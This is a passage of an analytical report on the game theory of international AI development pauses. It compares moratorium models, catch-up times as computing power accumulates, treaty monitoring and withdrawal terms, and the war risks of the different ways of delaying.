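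Roussel and colleagues model a moratorium with two states, each of which either pauses or races. Racing is faster but carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Without a catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*. The result also depends on the gap between the states' capabilities and on technological uncertainty, which makes the stronger state less sure of winning.

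The table, calculated from their formulas, shows how large *C* has to be before a state prefers to pause. Except where noted, the loser gets nothing and uncertainty is low.

| Situation | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, safe defeat worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Equal rivals, twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | any cost | 1.4 |
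| Follower with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Equal rivals both race if *C* is below 1.6, an outcome the paper calls Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome is Trust, and each rival pauses only if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, the outcome is Safe Harmony, and each pauses whatever the other does. The remaining outcome, Subversion, occurs only when the rivals are unequal. If *C* is 2, for example, the leader in the table pauses to avoid a catastrophe while the follower races to overtake it.

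Subversion is probably the most dangerous of these for peace. The leader sees that it is losing its advantage because of its own restraint, which gives it a motive for preventive war. The model doesn't include preventive war or attacks on suspected cheaters. It also assumes that the states choose only once. Its designers expect that adding more states would make a joint pause less likely.

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because experts, voters and governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. But impressive progress can also convince governments that superintelligence is possible, which in the model reduces technological uncertainty and makes racing more attractive. Growing concern about AI may therefore not lead to a pause.

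### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

An agreement that works at first may become unstable later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader six months ahead of a follower. If the leader stops alone, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because it makes most of its early progress by copying the leader and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their computing power still doubles every six months. The longer the pause has lasted, therefore, the faster the country that is behind can catch up if it secretly resumes work. Catching up takes 12 months if it resumes at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it resumes after a year and 5.7 months if it resumes after two years.

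Gan values a joint pause at 2.5 for each country, cheating without a timely response at 3.2, and an open race at 1. Neither country gains by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1), or about 32 percent. As the time left to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, so monitoring costs more. In the main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months. If the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement can't begin at the original cost.

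Gan chose these values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. But the example raises doubts about long pauses. Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. To last five years, their agreement would need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or larger benefits from cooperation.

In the model, a country responds to cheating by restarting its own AI development. This is much safer than bombing a data centre, but it takes time to work. A government with a year to respond has time to restart, but if it has only weeks, it may think an attack is its only option. Accumulating chips could shorten the time available and so make force more tempting, even if neither country has become more hostile.

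The end of a pause could be dangerous too. Bostrom calls unused computing power and improved methods an overhang, which could cause explosive progress once the pause ends. At Gan's growth rate, computing power would increase 256-fold in four years. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so research would go about 16 times faster and a year's work would take a little over three weeks.

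Faster progress after a pause could reduce the risk of accidents. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that an early pause can lower the total risk, because a laboratory with more computing power later spends less time at each dangerous level of ability. In its example, a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk instead. The benefit of pausing early also depends on risk rising only in proportion to speed. That assumption is unsafe for war, because the same shift in power is more likely to cause a preventive attack when it happens faster.

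The history of nuclear testing is a warning that a pause can reduce an activity without stopping preparations to resume it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed, and within about two months it had carried out dozens of tests, including the largest explosion humans have ever caused. The United States resumed within weeks of the Soviet Union.

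Governments could limit this build-up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow caps on chip production, so that no country could stockpile enough for a quick breakout. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisages raising the limit on training runs in steps instead of removing it at once. Finke warns that a fixed end date would encourage companies to prepare for a burst of development. Finke would set one only at first, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to continue.

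The treaties that Finke surveyed deal mainly with individual countries that want to leave, and none specifies conditions for ending the whole agreement. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI treaty, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months and make the departing country give up or disable its large chip clusters. Longer notice gives other countries more time to negotiate, but also more time to attack before the departing country is free to build.

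### Comparing the kinds of delay

Sabotage is the riskiest way to gain time because it depends on hostile acts or the threat of them. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists steps that go as far as threats against targets unrelated to AI. A state might prefer sabotage to losing the race, but each attack would give its rival a reason to retaliate or hide its work.

A leading developer that uses its lead to work on safety gains only a little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while Gan's example allows twelve months. Letting China catch up might calm China, but not if the developer keeps a nearly finished AGI secret, because outsiders then can't tell whether the developer is testing the system for safety or preparing to use it against them. The pause is more likely to calm rivals if they can confirm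 that the armed forces aren't using the system.

A longer national moratorium has a less predictable effect. If the leader adopts one and its rival keeps going, the rival eventually overtakes it, and the former leader may become desperate to stop the new leader. If the follower adopts one, it falls further behind. Gan also finds that some domestic safety rules raise the global risk of losing control of AI, because they slow the leader just when its rival can catch up with very capable systems of its own. A national moratorium makes most sense when it is short, reversible, and offered as an invitation for the other side to do the same.

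Only an international pause can last for years without one side deliberately giving up its position, and this is its main advantage. In Gan's example, a 12-month joint pause reduces the risk of losing control of AI from 80 to 27 percent, hardly better than the 29 percent from a unilateral pause of the same length. A two-year joint pause reduces it to 7 percent, assuming that both countries comply and that the first to finish the transition ends the danger for both. These figures exclude the risk of war.

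A long agreement is least likely to lead to war if neither the United States nor China can veto inspections, if they limit the growth of computing power, and if they respond to cheating by resuming development before considering force. They would also need to relax the limits gradually as the agreement ended. If they couldn't agree on these terms, a pause of a few months would probably be safer than a five-year treaty that neither trusted.
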